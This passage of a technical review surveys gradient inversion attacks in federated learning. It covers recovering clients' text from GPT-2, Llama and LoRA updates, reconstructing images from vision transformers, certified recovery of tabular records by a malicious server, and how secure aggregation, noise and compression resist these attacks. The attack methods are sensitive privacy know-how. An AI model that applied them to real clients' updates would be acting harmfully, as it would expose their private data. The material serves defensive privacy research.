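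A similar test should work on FFA-LoRA. The rows of matrix B's gradient are weighted sums of the vectors Axₜ, so the server can multiply every embedding in the vocabulary by A and check whether each result lies in the span of those rows. Here the rank r has to be larger than the number of tokens. The vectors Axₜ have only r entries each, so r or more of them normally span the entire space, and every candidate passes.

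### DAGER on complete gradients

Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024), in *DAGER*, built an attack on this test. They first applied it to complete gradients, where the limit on the number of tokens is the width d of the model instead of the rank of an adapter. The server is honest-but-curious and needs neither the labels nor the gradient of the embedding table. The attack runs as follows:

1. Take the gradient of the first attention layer's query matrix, one of three matrices that transform every token's embedding there, and find its span.
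2. For every token in the vocabulary, and for every position if the embedding depends on it, compute the distance between the embedding and the span. Keep the tokens whose distance is almost zero.
3. Build sentences one token at a time. Run each partial sentence through the first block of the model, and keep it only if the result lies in the span of the second attention layer's gradient.

The third step works well for decoders such as GPT-2 and Llama. The result at each position depends only on the token there and the ones before it, so the server can reject a wrong continuation immediately. In encoders such as BERT, every position depends on the whole sentence, so the server has to test complete sentences. Petrov and colleagues capped this search at ten million combinations.

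One test used GPT-2, which has a width of 768, and a batch of 32 sentences totaling 391 tokens. The first check reduced about 50,000 possible opening tokens to fewer than 300, and the second left exactly the 32 correct ones.

Petrov and colleagues scored the results with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the reconstruction shares with the original, and ROUGE-2, which does the same for pairs of adjacent words. A score of 100 is perfect. The table shows ROUGE-1 for film reviews from the Rotten Tomatoes dataset:

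| Sentences in the batch | GPT-2 (width 768) | Llama-2 7B (width 4,096) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 32 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 2.8 | 97.9 |
| 128 | 0.0 | 99.7 |

The attack on GPT-2 becomes much less effective once the number of tokens in the batch exceeds the model's width, but it still recovers almost all the text from the larger model. This is contrary to the usual expectation that larger models are harder to attack. On GPT-2 with only eight of these sentences, DAGER scored 100, compared with 6.1 for TAG and 6.8 for LAMP, a matching attack that favours fluent text.

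On BERT, DAGER scored only 37.1 for eight sentences because the search became too large. DAGER can also be slow on large decoders, taking about five hours for a batch of 128 reviews on Llama-2.

The attack uses no information about which sentences are likely, so the words and their order must come from the update rather than from plausible guessing. It also still works after several local steps, because the embeddings entering the first layer don't depend on the weights being trained. With 16 sentences, mini-batches of four and ten passes through the data, ROUGE-1 was still 95.4. A learning rate five times as high reduced it to 84.2, probably because the inputs to the second layer then changed too much during training.

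### Text recovery from adapter updates

To attack LoRA at rank 256, Petrov and colleagues ran the same checks on the gradient of matrix A. They first trained the model for three epochs because starting matrix B at zero lowers the rank of A's gradient during the first few steps. The recovered text scored 94.8 on ROUGE-1 and 94.2 on ROUGE-2.

The details of this experiment are inconsistent. The appendix describes Llama-3.1 8B with batches of four sentences, while the main text refers to Llama-2 and the results caption gives 16 sentences as the default. Batches of four fit the theory better, because most of these reviews have 10 to 27 words and 16 of them could easily exceed 256 tokens.

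Liu, Li and colleagues ran DAGER on a different model, OpenLLaMA-3B, also at rank 256. They used SST-2, a dataset of short film review excerpts, as well as the longer Rotten Tomatoes sentences. ROUGE-1 fell quickly as the batches grew:

| Sentences in the batch | SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.3 | 59.1 |
| 8 | 81.0 | 19.3 |
| 16 | 42.3 | 1.4 |

With complete gradients, Petrov and colleagues had recovered 16 sentences from either dataset almost perfectly, so LoRA protects text here. The protection would be stronger at lower ranks. Sami and colleagues point out that ranks typically lie between 1 and 64, and at rank 16 a single 20-word sentence has too many tokens for DAGER.

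A server might get around this limit, because the limit applies to each matrix separately. The query, key and value matrices of an attention layer all receive the same embeddings. If the client trains an adapter for each, the server gets three sets of r rows, which together could span the embeddings of up to 3r tokens. Another round on the same text would add more rows, since the embeddings entering the first layer stay the same. Petrov and colleagues describe the check for one matrix at a time and do not combine matrices or rounds.

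Repeated words also help the server with some models. Llama adds positional information inside the attention layer, so a word that occurs ten times has the same embedding each time and counts as one token in the first check. The occurrences count separately in the second check, because by then each one's representation includes information from the words before it.

*FedSpy-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) uses the span to guide a search instead of filtering a list. It adjusts dummy embeddings until their gradient matches the client's, and penalizes embeddings for moving in directions that the gradient does not constrain. This penalty is less strict than DAGER's test, which may help when the adapter's span is incomplete. The attack then works out the word order by trying each recovered token in each position and comparing the resulting gradient with the client's.

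Meerza and colleagues designed this method to work on encoder, decoder and encoder-decoder models. They tested it with two adapter methods for federated learning, SLoRA and FedAdapter, and report that it consistently outperformed earlier attacks.

An attacker may want only the names and phone numbers in a text. Zhang and colleagues tested ReCIT, an attack that extracts tokens from an adapter update and then uses what the model has memorised to infer personal information. They attacked models that clients had fine-tuned on the Enron emails and two other text datasets. The share of personal information recovered fell steadily as the batch size rose from 2 to 16 to 128, whether clients used LoRA, one of two other methods that train few parameters, or full fine-tuning.

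Liu, Li and colleagues proposed a defence in which clients encrypt a few columns of A so that the server can still add them up. Each column corresponds to one entry of every embedding. Encrypting a single column reduced DAGER's ROUGE-1 from 90.3 to 66.4 on four SST-2 sentences. On eight or more sentences, the score fell to zero.

This effect is surprisingly strong for one missing entry, and it may depend on DAGER not being adapted to the defence. A server that knew which column was missing could delete the same entry from every embedding in the vocabulary and compare the remaining entries. Clients shuffle the columns to hide which one is missing, but with one encrypted column the server would have only a few thousand possibilities to try.

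### Image patches without a vocabulary

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch like a token. DAGER does not work on vision transformers because there is no list of all possible patches. Attackers have to search for the image by matching gradients, as they do with other image classifiers. In their survey, Guo, Wang and colleagues attacked vision transformers that clients had fine-tuned with LoRA. They recovered low-resolution images but failed on high-resolution ones, and smaller pretrained models leaked less.

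In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues looked more closely at why these attacks fail. They used ViT-Small, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. LoRA at rank 128 cuts the model's gradient from about 21 million values to 3.5 million. That is still more than a thousand times the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image, so having too few gradient values does not explain why the image is hard to reconstruct.

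They started from GIAS, a 2021 attack by Jeon and colleagues that uses an image generator in its search. The server knew the labels and had a generator trained on similar images. For single CIFAR-10 images, GIAS reached an average PSNR of 15.77 dB and an SSIM of 0.34. Different starting points led to different pictures, some with recognisable patches in the wrong places. These reconstructions produced almost the same gradients as the real images.

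Badiya and colleagues attribute this to missing information about position. A vision transformer gets the position of each patch only from a vector, called a positional embedding, that is added to the patch's token. With LoRA these vectors are normally frozen, so clients send no gradients for them. The adapter gradients are sums over all patches, like the sum over tokens above, and reveal little about which patch contributed what.

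They address this by having the server prescribe a model with trainable positional embeddings in every layer. The model adds each embedding to the token at one position, so the embedding's gradient is the error at that position. The client sends a separate gradient vector for every patch position, so the gradients are not mixed across the image.

The addition is small. ViT-Small has 12 layers and a width of 384. If it splits a CIFAR image into 64 patches and adds one extra token for classification, the new gradients contain about 300,000 numbers, less than a tenth of what the client already sends. They improved GIAS by 10 dB. The table also shows APRIL and GradViT, two attacks designed for vision transformers that search without a generator:

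| Attack | PSNR without positional gradients | PSNR with positional gradients |
|---|---|---|
| APRIL | 12.75 | 12.03 |
| GradViT | 15.03 | 16.62 |
| GIAS | 15.77 | 25.91 |

GIAS used the same generator in both columns, so the improvement must come from the extra gradients. A test on handwritten characters supports this, because positional gradients raised the PSNR from 11.31 to 22.11 dB even though the generator was trained only on CIFAR photographs. On faces at 128 by 128 pixels, PSNR rose from 11.71 to 19.54 dB, and the reconstructions showed recognisable individuals.

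However, only GIAS gained much. The positional gradients seem to help most when the attacker already has a good description of what images look like.

### Initialisation, rank and batch size

The 15.77 and 25.91 dB figures come from adapters whose matrices both start with random numbers. With the usual zeros in matrix B, GIAS reached 13.48 dB without positional gradients and 23.47 dB with them. These tests used a single training step, so matrix A's gradient was zero and the server could use only the gradients of matrix B and the classification layer, plus the positional gradients where the model had them.

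This is the closest available evidence on sharing only matrix B. In the standard setup, the attacker's reconstruction scored 13.48 dB, little better than the score of about 12 dB for an average-coloured picture on CIFAR-10. The result with positional gradients shows that matrix B's gradient does not protect the image once the client also sends something that locates the patches. The experiment resembles only the first round of FFA-LoRA, because matrix B is no longer zero in later rounds.

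Other choices of starting weights mattered even more. With LoRA-One, another adapter initialisation, GIAS scored 10.32 dB both with and without positional gradients. When Badiya and colleagues pretrained the transformer on CIFAR instead of ImageNet, the result with positional gradients fell from 25.91 to 17.67 dB. They suggest that richer pretrained features make the search easier. The strongest results therefore depend on a favourable pretrained model, initialisation and architecture.

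Lowering the rank did little to stop the improved attack. Badiya and colleagues tested ranks of 16, 32, 64 and 128. At rank 16, where the adapters have an eighth as many parameters as at rank 128, positional gradients still raised PSNR by 10.67 dB and SSIM by 0.51. These gradients are the same size at every rank, which may explain why they remained useful.

Larger batches were a much better protection. The table shows results at rank 128, with the faces reduced to 64 by 64 pixels:

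| Images in the batch | CIFAR-10, PSNR with positional gradients | CIFAR-10, SSIM with positional gradients | Faces, PSNR without | Faces, PSNR with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.91 | 0.79 | 12.48 | 22.44 |
| 4 | 20.97 | 0.63 | 11.00 | 17.25 |
| 16 | 13.71 | 0.24 | 10.80 | 12.79 |
| 32 | 11.83 | 0.11 | 10.63 | 11.89 |

The gradient for one position is a sum over all the images in the batch, so it mixes the client photographs together, though positions such as the top left and bottom right corners remain distinguishable. With a batch of 32 CIFAR-10 images, the attack achieved no better PSNR than filling each image with an average colour would.

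Taking several local steps had a similar effect. Badiya and colleagues gave each client 16 images and had it take two to eight steps before sending its update. GIAS scored 10.8 to 11.0 dB without positional gradients and 13.1 to 13.6 dB with them. The difference is statistically significant, but SSIM stayed below 0.24, so the reconstructions preserved little structure. GradViT reached about 14 dB in the same setting without positional gradients, although its LPIPS was worse than the improved GIAS's.

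The attacker did better by simulating the client's local steps than by treating the whole update as one step. For GIAS, the gain was 2.3 to 2.8 dB. Simulating the steps requires the server to know how many the client took and in what batches, which it often does because it sets the training schedule.

### A server that chooses the architecture

Badiya and colleagues describe their server as honest-but-curious. They argue that the server always defines the model in federated learning, and that theirs does not change the clients' training procedure or hide malicious weights. In their view, a malicious server would hand out a model that serves the attack at the clients' expense, whereas clients benefit from the new architecture. With LoRA, trainable positional embeddings raised accuracy from 97.7% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.4% to 85.0% on a dataset of car models.

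This last argument is about whether the clients lose accuracy, not why the server changed the model. Badiya and colleagues introduced the embeddings to expose positions, and a server that changes a model to make updates leak more is malicious in the sense used here, even if the model also becomes slightly more accurate. The accuracy gain on CIFAR-10 is no larger than the variation between training runs.

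The distinction is less clear in practice, because other researchers had already proposed positional embeddings in every layer to improve accuracy. A developer could adopt them for that reason, and a curious server could later exploit the gradients without having changed anything. Clients would be as exposed as if the server had added the embeddings itself.

In this attack, the client no longer sends only adapter updates. When the server receives only the adapter and classifier gradients of a standard model, the result is 13.48 dB, or 15.77 dB if matrix B does not start at zero. A client can guard against the stronger attack by checking which parameters the server asks it to train, since the extra embeddings are visible among them.

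Other attacks on adapters clearly require a malicious server. PEFTLeak, which Sami and colleagues published in 2025, targets adapters that contain an activation function. The server alters the pretrained model so that image patches reach the adapter undistorted, and sets the adapter's weights so that different patches activate different units. It can then recover each patch by dividing a weight gradient by a bias gradient. LoRA has no such activation function, so MineGrad, also by Sami and colleagues, poisons the position vectors, attention weights and LoRA matrices to make each column of matrix B's gradient consist mostly of one token. This reveals up to r tokens per layer, and the server combines several layers, so the rank doesn't limit the total as it does in DAGER. MineGrad works on text and images. Sami and colleagues concede that the poisoned model may train badly, but argue that clients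 may not notice because training often runs in the background. In Badiya and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, PEFTLeak had a lower PSNR than their own attack for single images, at 16.25 dB, but held up better in batches of 32, with 14.36 dB and an SSIM of 0.59. When they ran PEFTLeak throughout federated training, it stopped recovering anything once the clients' updates had changed the poisoned weights.

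## 2021 to 2026: does reconstruction work under realistic training?

In the adapter experiments, using batches of 32 images and several local steps protected clients better than lowering the adapter rank did. Many researchers expect these ordinary conditions to defeat most attacks on full model updates too. Huang and colleagues found in 2021 that a leading attack relied on labels and batch statistics that clients need not share. Sceptics have since identified trained weights, larger images and modern architectures as further obstacles. Other researchers have responded with attacks on batches of 64, 128 and 2,048 examples, though each attack depends on particular conditions.

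### The sceptics' case

In 2025, the computer security conference USENIX Security published two surveys of these attacks, both with titles beginning "SoK" (systematisation of knowledge). In the one that includes experiments, Du, Hu and colleagues conclude that the attacks are constrained, fragile and easy to defend against.

They rank what attackers assume by how easily a real server could obtain it:

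| Level | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| 0 | The update, the model, and the number and size of the examples |
| 1 | General priors, such as the smoothness of images |
| 2 | Data similar to the client's, for training a generator |
| 3 | The client's learning rate, local batch size and number of passes |
| 4 | Batch-normalisation statistics |
| 5 | The power to alter the model or protocol |

Du and colleagues consider only levels 0 and 1 easily available. By that standard, many of the attacks that recovered images from heavily pruned updates are unrealistic, because they used generators or enhancement networks trained on similar images. Excluding level 3 is debatable, since many servers set the training schedule.

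In one study, attacks worked only early in training, and small design choices such as skip connections and ReLU strongly affected the results. The reconstructions also lacked the details that would make a picture sensitive. Simple processing of the gradient, including quantisation, stopped the attacks without much loss of accuracy.

The other survey, also titled *SoK*, is by Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, who classify attacks by what the attacker knows and can do. Valadi and colleagues cite its observation that attackers still match gradients much as Zhu, Liu and Han did in 2019 and mainly vary their assumptions. Guo and colleagues tested the main types of attack and also found them far more limited than the early demonstrations suggested. They considered gradient-matching searches the most practical attacks despite their poor results, because attacks that use generators depend on too many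 assumptions and clients can easily detect altered models.

### How batches and local steps hide the data

Larger batches protect clients mainly because the attacker has to work out which part of the averaged gradient came from which image.

Local steps add to this mixing and also change the model as the client trains. Take the model wx + c from the earlier sections, with w = 1, c = 0 and a learning rate of 0.1. The client first trains on x = 2 and y = 1, which gives a gradient of (2, 1) and moves the model to w = 0.8 and c = −0.1. Its next example is x = 1 and y = 0. The original model would have given a gradient of (1, 1) here, but the new one gives (0.7, 0.7).

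The server receives only the total change. Dividing it by −0.1 gives (2.7, 1.7), and dividing the weight entry by the bias entry gives 1.59, a mixture of the inputs 2 and 1. Simulating both steps would help, as in the adapter attacks, but the attacker needs the learning rate and has to guess which example came first. Du and colleagues prove that reconstruction becomes harder as the number of local steps grows.

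With a small learning rate, the model hardly changes between steps, so the total update is close to the gradient of one large batch. In that case, twelve steps on 16 images each protect a client about as well as a single batch of 192 images.

### Single images and modern networks

Valadi and colleagues gave the attacker the easiest case, a single image, one local step and a known label. They matched the direction of the gradient, as Geiping and colleagues had, and added total variation and estimated normalisation statistics as priors. They did not use a trained generator. To find a vulnerable photograph, they tried five ImageNet pictures on Swin-T, an image transformer, and kept the one that leaked most. They then attacked each network 30 times with different starting points and settings. The table shows the best reconstructions at 224 by 224 pixels:

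| Network | SSIM | What is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 0.387 | Some recognisable structure |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.343 | Faint overall colour |
| SwinV2-T | 0.338 | Faint overall colour |
| MaxViT-T | 0.214 | Almost only noise |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.017 | Almost only noise |
| Swin-T, two images | 0.108 | Almost only noise |

Adding a second image was therefore enough to protect the most vulnerable network. The attack also failed on three object detectors (YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and DETR) when clients trained them in the usual way.

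Batch normalisation makes reconstruction harder. During training, the layer uses statistics from the client's own data, so the gradient depends on the unknown image in a more complicated way. When clients instead used fixed running averages (inference mode), which they would not normally do in training, attacks recovered faint image structure from YOLOv8-nano, and a standard ResNet-18 became vulnerable. A ResNet-18 with normalisation and ReLU before each convolution was vulnerable even in training mode.

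Valadi and colleagues conclude that an honest-but-curious server without a learned prior is unlikely to reconstruct images from modern, well-tuned networks. They exclude common medical systems from this conclusion because their small convolutional networks and low-resolution scans resemble the settings in which the attack worked. The study tested only one target image per setting.

### Missing information or a failed search

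To find out why their attacks failed, Valadi and colleagues designed a test that follows a straight line from noise x₀ to the true image x:

x(α) = (1 − α) x₀ + α x

At points along this line, they take a small step towards the true image and measure how much the gradient distance falls. They compare this with ten steps of the same length in random, smooth directions. The non-specificity rate ν is the share of tests in which at least one random step reduced the distance more. When ν is close to 0, reducing the distance tends to lead towards the image, but when it is close to 1, the distance gives a search that starts from noise no useful direction.

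The next table includes networks adapted to CIFAR-10, whose small images need less downsampling at the start of the network:

| Network and setting | ν | Did the attack work? |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T, CIFAR-10 | 0.00 | Yes |
| YOLOv8-nano, inference mode | 0.00 | Partly |
| ConvNeXt-T, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | No |
| SwinV2-T, CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | Yes |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 0.09 | No |
| RetinaNet, inference mode | 0.68 | No |
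| MaxViT-T, CIFAR-10 | 0.76 | No |
| DETR | 0.91 | No |
| YOLOv8-nano, training mode | 0.97 | No |

Every attack with a high ν failed. Valadi and colleagues count this as a form of missing information, but it does not prove that several images fit the gradient. The gradient distance could be zero only at the true image and still give no indication of whether a search is getting closer to it.

ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T are harder to explain, because the attack failed even though the distance pointed towards the image. In the earlier experiment with partly noisy starting images, the reconstructions for these two networks were only about as good as the starting images. Valadi and colleagues infer that many images fit these gradients about equally well. They could test this more directly by checking whether the failed reconstructions match the client's gradient as closely as near-copies of the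 true image do. ν does not explain the ImageNet results, since it was 0 for every network at that resolution, including those that resisted the attack.

Fan, Wang and colleagues made the more direct comparison in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, using a network with three hidden layers. The older attack of Zhao and colleagues stopped at a gradient distance of 0.15 to 0.2. True images with noise of 16/255 added to every pixel stayed below 0.1, so the attack had not found a match. Fan and colleagues conclude that attacks fail because of poor optimisation, and that several images rarely share a gradient. But their test network was fully connected, and in such networks simple division recovers a single input exactly, so the gradients certainly contained enough information to identify the image. That is much less clear for a vision transformer. In the adapter attacks on ViT-Small, wrong pictures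 produced almost the same gradients as the real ones, which is a counterexample to the claim that images rarely share a gradient.

### Larger batches in pretrained networks

Fan and colleagues then built an attack, FedLeak, around two changes to the search. At each iteration, it compares only the half of the entries that are largest in the dummy gradient. It also computes the slope of the distance D at two points, the current guess x̂ and a point a small distance φ along the slope, and follows the mixture

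0.3 ∇D(x̂) + 0.7 ∇D(x̂ + φ)

If the two slopes point in opposite directions, they partly cancel and shorten the step, which keeps the search from jumping back and forth across a minimum. On CIFAR-10 batches of 32, matching half the entries gave a PSNR of 21.3 dB, compared with 15.1 dB when matching all of them.

To choose realistic settings, they reviewed published applications and software libraries. Typical batches had 16 to 64 examples, and clients usually took one local step or made one pass through their data. The main experiments used a ten-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, with attacks at several points up to round 10,000. The server had no generator and no batch statistics. The table shows PSNR in decibels after one local step:

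| Images in the batch | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Skin lesions | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 23.1 | 20.1 | 23.4 | 18.4 |
| 32 | 21.3 | 19.1 | 22.5 | 17.7 |
| 64 | 19.8 | 19.0 | 22.2 | 16.1 |

Geiping and colleagues' attack reached a PSNR of only 9.4 to 10.3 dB on the same CIFAR-10 batches. Unknown labels hindered FedLeak little, because it correctly inferred 97% of them in ImageNet batches of 64 and 92% in batches of 128. Pretrained weights lowered the PSNR by about 2 dB compared with random ones, and further training made little difference, contrary to what Du and colleagues had found with earlier attacks.

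Local steps protected clients more. On the tissue slides, with 16 images per step, the PSNR of the reconstructions fell from 18.4 dB after one step to 15.6 dB after four and 13.6 dB after twelve. Three volunteers judged that 20.4% of the twelve-step reconstructions clearly showed the same content as the original. That is a serious leak for the patients, but the figure may overstate it because slides of the same tissue look alike and the researchers paired each original with the reconstruction most similar to it. The extra steps reduced the model's accuracy from about 90% to 85%.

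These results are hard to reconcile with those of Valadi and colleagues, whose attack failed on two images, whereas FedLeak recovered much of a batch of 64. The networks differ, but FedLeak also reached 15.6 dB on a vision transformer with batches of 32 tissue slides. Valadi's team did not try FedLeak, so their failures may partly reflect a weaker search. The mode of the batch-normalisation layers could also matter. No one appears to have published a test of both attacks on the same network.

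Another reply to the sceptics concerns the network's starting weights. In *Cracking Federated Privacy*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues noticed that some common ways of initialising a network produce gradients with more zeros, and that existing attacks do worse on these gradients. Their attack first matches the gradient's direction, with more emphasis on entries that are non-zero in the client's gradient, and then matches the sizes of the entries. In the best case, this raised PSNR on CIFAR images from 25.4 to 47.7 dB, at which point the reconstruction is nearly an exact copy.

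### Certified recovery with a malicious server

A Swedish pilot project prompted the feasibility study. Two healthcare providers used tables of patient data to train a model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The country's data protection authority warned that gradient inversion could expose patients' data, and the project went no further. Models for such tables often begin with a fully connected layer, so the sceptics' results for image networks do not apply to them.

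Tables pose a different problem for the attacker, because a wrong row of numbers can look as plausible as the right one. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that proves which rows are correct. It requires a malicious server, which gives all units in the first layer the same weights but different biases, so each unit switches on at a different threshold. After rescaling, the difference between two neighbouring units' weight gradients is a weighted sum of only the records that lie between their thresholds. If only one record lies there, dividing this difference by the matching difference in the bias gradients recovers the record exactly.

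To check that a record is alone, the server divides the interval further in the next round and changes the output weights, which also changes the errors. Suppose the first round gave 2x₁ + x₂. If the next round separates the two records, the server might receive 3x₁ and 2x₂, which it can combine to get the earlier sum. If they are still together, it might receive 3x₁ + 2x₂, and no multiple of that equals 2x₁ + x₂. If the records are linearly independent, then with probability 1 the test succeeds only when each record is alone.

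When a client computed one gradient per round on 2,048 census records, the attack recovered all of them in 11 rounds with no false ones. An earlier attack had found almost 1,000 records after four rounds, but it also produced about 430 false ones, and the attacker could not tell the real records from the false ones.

The certificate is less reliable under FedAvg because the thresholds move as the client trains. In tests with 1,024 records, the attack recovered 259 to 863 of them after 30 rounds, depending on the batch size and number of passes. It also produced 18 to 182 false records.

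### Recovering a batch by peeling

An honest-but-curious server cannot set the thresholds, but in a layer with random weights, some ReLU units respond to only one example by chance, and division recovers that example. Earlier attacks stopped there, and examples that resemble the rest of the batch stayed hidden. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, continue by subtracting what they have found. The name refers to a code for repairing incomplete messages, which a receiver decodes in the same way. The attack works as follows:

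1. Divide each unit's weight gradient by its bias gradient to get a candidate example.
2. Merge identical candidates, since several units may isolate the same example.
3. Run each candidate through the model with every possible label. Accept it if one label gives the bias gradients that the client sent for those units.
4. Calculate the accepted examples' gradients and subtract them from the client's gradient.
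5. Repeat until no new candidate passes the check.

Take the two examples from the earlier sections, (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4, 0.1), and suppose that the second does not activate the first unit. The client sends:

| | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | −0.03, −0.12, −0.075 | −0.15 |
| Unit 2 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.18 | 0.40 |

The server divides the first row by its bias gradient to get the first example, (0.2, 0.8, 0.5). It then runs this example through the model to calculate its contribution to the second row, (0.07, 0.28, 0.175), and to that row's bias gradient, 0.35. Subtracting these contributions leaves (0.03, 0.02, 0.005) for the row and 0.05 for the bias gradient. Dividing the row by the bias gradient gives the second example, (0.6, 0.4, 0.1).

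The table shows the average share of the batch that the passive attack recovered exactly, using a layer of 1,000 units:

| Dataset | 64 examples | 128 examples | 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| Smartphone motion data | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

SPEAR++, an earlier passive attack that uses the gradient's low rank and sparsity, reaches about 65 examples with a layer of this size. Peeling does better but stops abruptly in larger batches, when every remaining unit responds to at least two unknown examples. In one batch of 256, it found 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 images in successive passes before stopping. Unusual images, often dark ones, come out first because they activate units that rarely respond to anything else, so peeling tends to expose first the people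 whose data differ most.

All these tests used FedSGD and a two-layer network with random weights, whose first layer was fully connected with ReLU. Image classifiers rarely have this structure. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave FedAvg and convolutional first layers to future work, so their results do not contradict those of Valadi and colleagues, who used networks with a different structure. But their results show that a batch size of 128 does not always protect the training data, even against a server that follows the protocol.

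### Pruning and quantisation against these attacks

Fan and colleagues found that FedLeak recovered images almost as well from the largest 20% of gradient entries as from the whole gradient, while the smallest 20% revealed very little. But many clients would send only 1% of the entries or less. *Cracking Federated Privacy* also reports significant leakage when pruning is too weak.

The evidence on quantisation conflicts. Du and colleagues consider it an effective defence that preserves accuracy. In Fan's tests with one local step, it was the only one of several defences to push PSNR below 10 dB, but the model's accuracy fell to about 10%. Random guessing would give about 20% if the five tissue classes are equally common, so this rounding had ruined the model. As with the 8-bit integers of 2019, the result may reflect one way of rounding more than quantisation in general.

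No published study has tested peeling or the certified attack against compressed updates. Both attacks rely on exact arithmetic and ran in 64-bit precision. Even at that precision, numerical errors kept Diana and colleagues from recovering all the smartphone motion data.

In the peeling example, suppose the client rounds every number to the nearest multiple of 0.025. The first row becomes (−0.025, −0.125, −0.075) with a bias gradient of −0.15, and division gives (0.17, 0.83, 0.5). No value is off by more than 0.04. The server then subtracts this slightly wrong example from the second row. Even if it calculates the output error correctly, it recovers (0.83, 0.17, 0) instead of (0.6, 0.4, 0.1). The largest error grows to 0.23 in one step, and it would probably keep growing in a long chain. The check in step 3 would also reject genuine examples unless the server allowed some tolerance, which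 would let false ones through.

Top-k would interrupt the chain differently, by denying the server the complete image it needs to calculate what to subtract. The server could still recover the brightest pixels of an isolated image if it received the bias gradient. Other units that isolate the same image would not supply the missing pixels, because their rows are multiples of one another and lose the same faint pixels first. Random-k removes different pixels from each row, so a server could combine several rows to reconstruct the image. Choosing entries at random may therefore protect a client less against this attack than keeping the largest ones.

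## Secure aggregation and differential privacy, alone and combined with compression

Most attacks, including peeling, need a single client's exact update, but secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of many clients' updates. Differential privacy adds noise, which limits what any attack can reveal, including future ones. Clients can combine either method with compression, but only with some kinds and in some orders.

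### Hiding each update in a sum

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol for phones in which random masks hide the updates and cancel when the server adds them up. Suppose one client's update is 5, another's is 8, and arithmetic wraps around from 99 to 0. The clients agree on a random mask, 61, which the server does not know. The first client adds the mask and sends 66. The second subtracts it, gets −53, and sends 47. The server adds the messages to get 113, which wraps around to 13, the correct sum. Neither message reveals anything by itself, because a random mask makes every number from 0 to 99 equally likely.

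A real update has millions of entries, and each needs its own mask value. Each pair of clients derives a secret seed from public keys exchanged through the server, then expands the seed into a mask as long as the update. Each client adds or subtracts the mask it shares with each other client.

If a phone disconnects, its partners' masks no longer cancel. The phones prepare for this by splitting their secret keys into shares and giving them to each other. When one drops out, the others send the server enough shares to calculate and remove its masks. But a phone that was only slow might still deliver its update, and the server could then unmask it. To prevent this, each phone adds a second mask generated from a private seed, as *LightSecAgg* (2021) explains. The others help the server remove either a phone's shared masks or its private one, but not both.

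In the original protocol, the server's work grows with the square of the number of clients, N. According to *DisAgg* (2026), a later version called SecAgg+ pairs each client with only a few others, which reduces the growth to N log N.

### What the sum still reveals

If the attacker does not care whose data it recovers, Liu and colleagues treat the summed gradient as the gradient of one larger batch, and their error bounds stay the same. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that with a language model, the server may still learn that someone in the group typed a particular word, but not who typed it.

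The protection from secure aggregation therefore depends on how many clients take part. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025) gives typical figures of 5 to 10 clients per round for organisations such as hospitals, and hundreds to thousands for phones. If each client computes a gradient on 16 examples, five hospitals produce a combined batch of 80, while 500 phones produce one of 8,000. Peeling recovered nearly all the images in ImageNet batches of 128, although only on a small network with random weights. On such a network, five hospitals would get little protection. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), a study of question-answering systems, also found that summed gradients contained enough information for inversion.

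A malicious server can isolate one client's gradient by sending that client a different model from the others. If the other clients' model produces zero gradients in some layer, the sum for that layer is the victim's gradient alone. Sami and colleagues combined this trick with MineGrad, their attack on LoRA, and recovered text from summed gradients. Pruning gave little protection because it removed mostly zeros and kept the victim's entries. Clients could detect the trick by comparing fingerprints of the models they received.

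The server can also collude with clients. In the two-client example, if the first client shares its number, 5, with the server, the server can subtract it from 13 to get the second client's number.

Secure aggregation also protects only the users of systems that include it. *Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) names Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit scoring at WeBank, a Chinese bank, as applications of federated learning. Google researchers published the masking protocol in 2017, but the Gboard system that Yang, Andrew and colleagues described in 2018 did not use it.

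### Which compression methods work with masks

Masks cancel only if all clients send numbers that the server can add entry by entry. Random projection meets this condition when the clients use the same random vectors, because the sum of the projections is the projection of the sum. The gradient (8, 10, −6, −5) from the first section projects to 7 and −3. With the same two vectors, a second client's gradient of (2, −4, 5, 1) projects to 4 and 10. The server receives only the totals, 11 and 7, which are also the projections of the summed gradient, (10, 6, −1, −4).

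Top-k is incompatible with this masking because clients can select different entries. With k = 2, the first client would send entries 1 and 2, and the second would send entries 2 and 3, so their masks for entries 1 and 3 would not cancel. The clients could fill the gaps with masked zeros, but they would then send full-length messages and save nothing. Kato and colleagues note that in practice clients' top-k positions hardly overlap, especially when their data differ.

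The clients can instead agree in advance on which entries to send, or pick them at random. In *Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2021), each pair of clients uses a shared seed to choose which entries to mask. Both clients send those entries, so the masks cancel in the sum. Kato and colleagues prefer to keep top-k because it trains better models. They add up the updates inside a trusted execution environment, using an algorithm that hides which memory addresses it accesses.

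PowerSGD can work with masks if the clients share the matrix Q and send their message in two parts. Each client first sends a masked version of P = MQ, where M is its update matrix. The server adds these, makes the columns of the sum orthogonal and returns the result, P̂. Each client then sends a masked version of MᵀP̂. Adapter updates can also be masked, since all clients train the same parameters.

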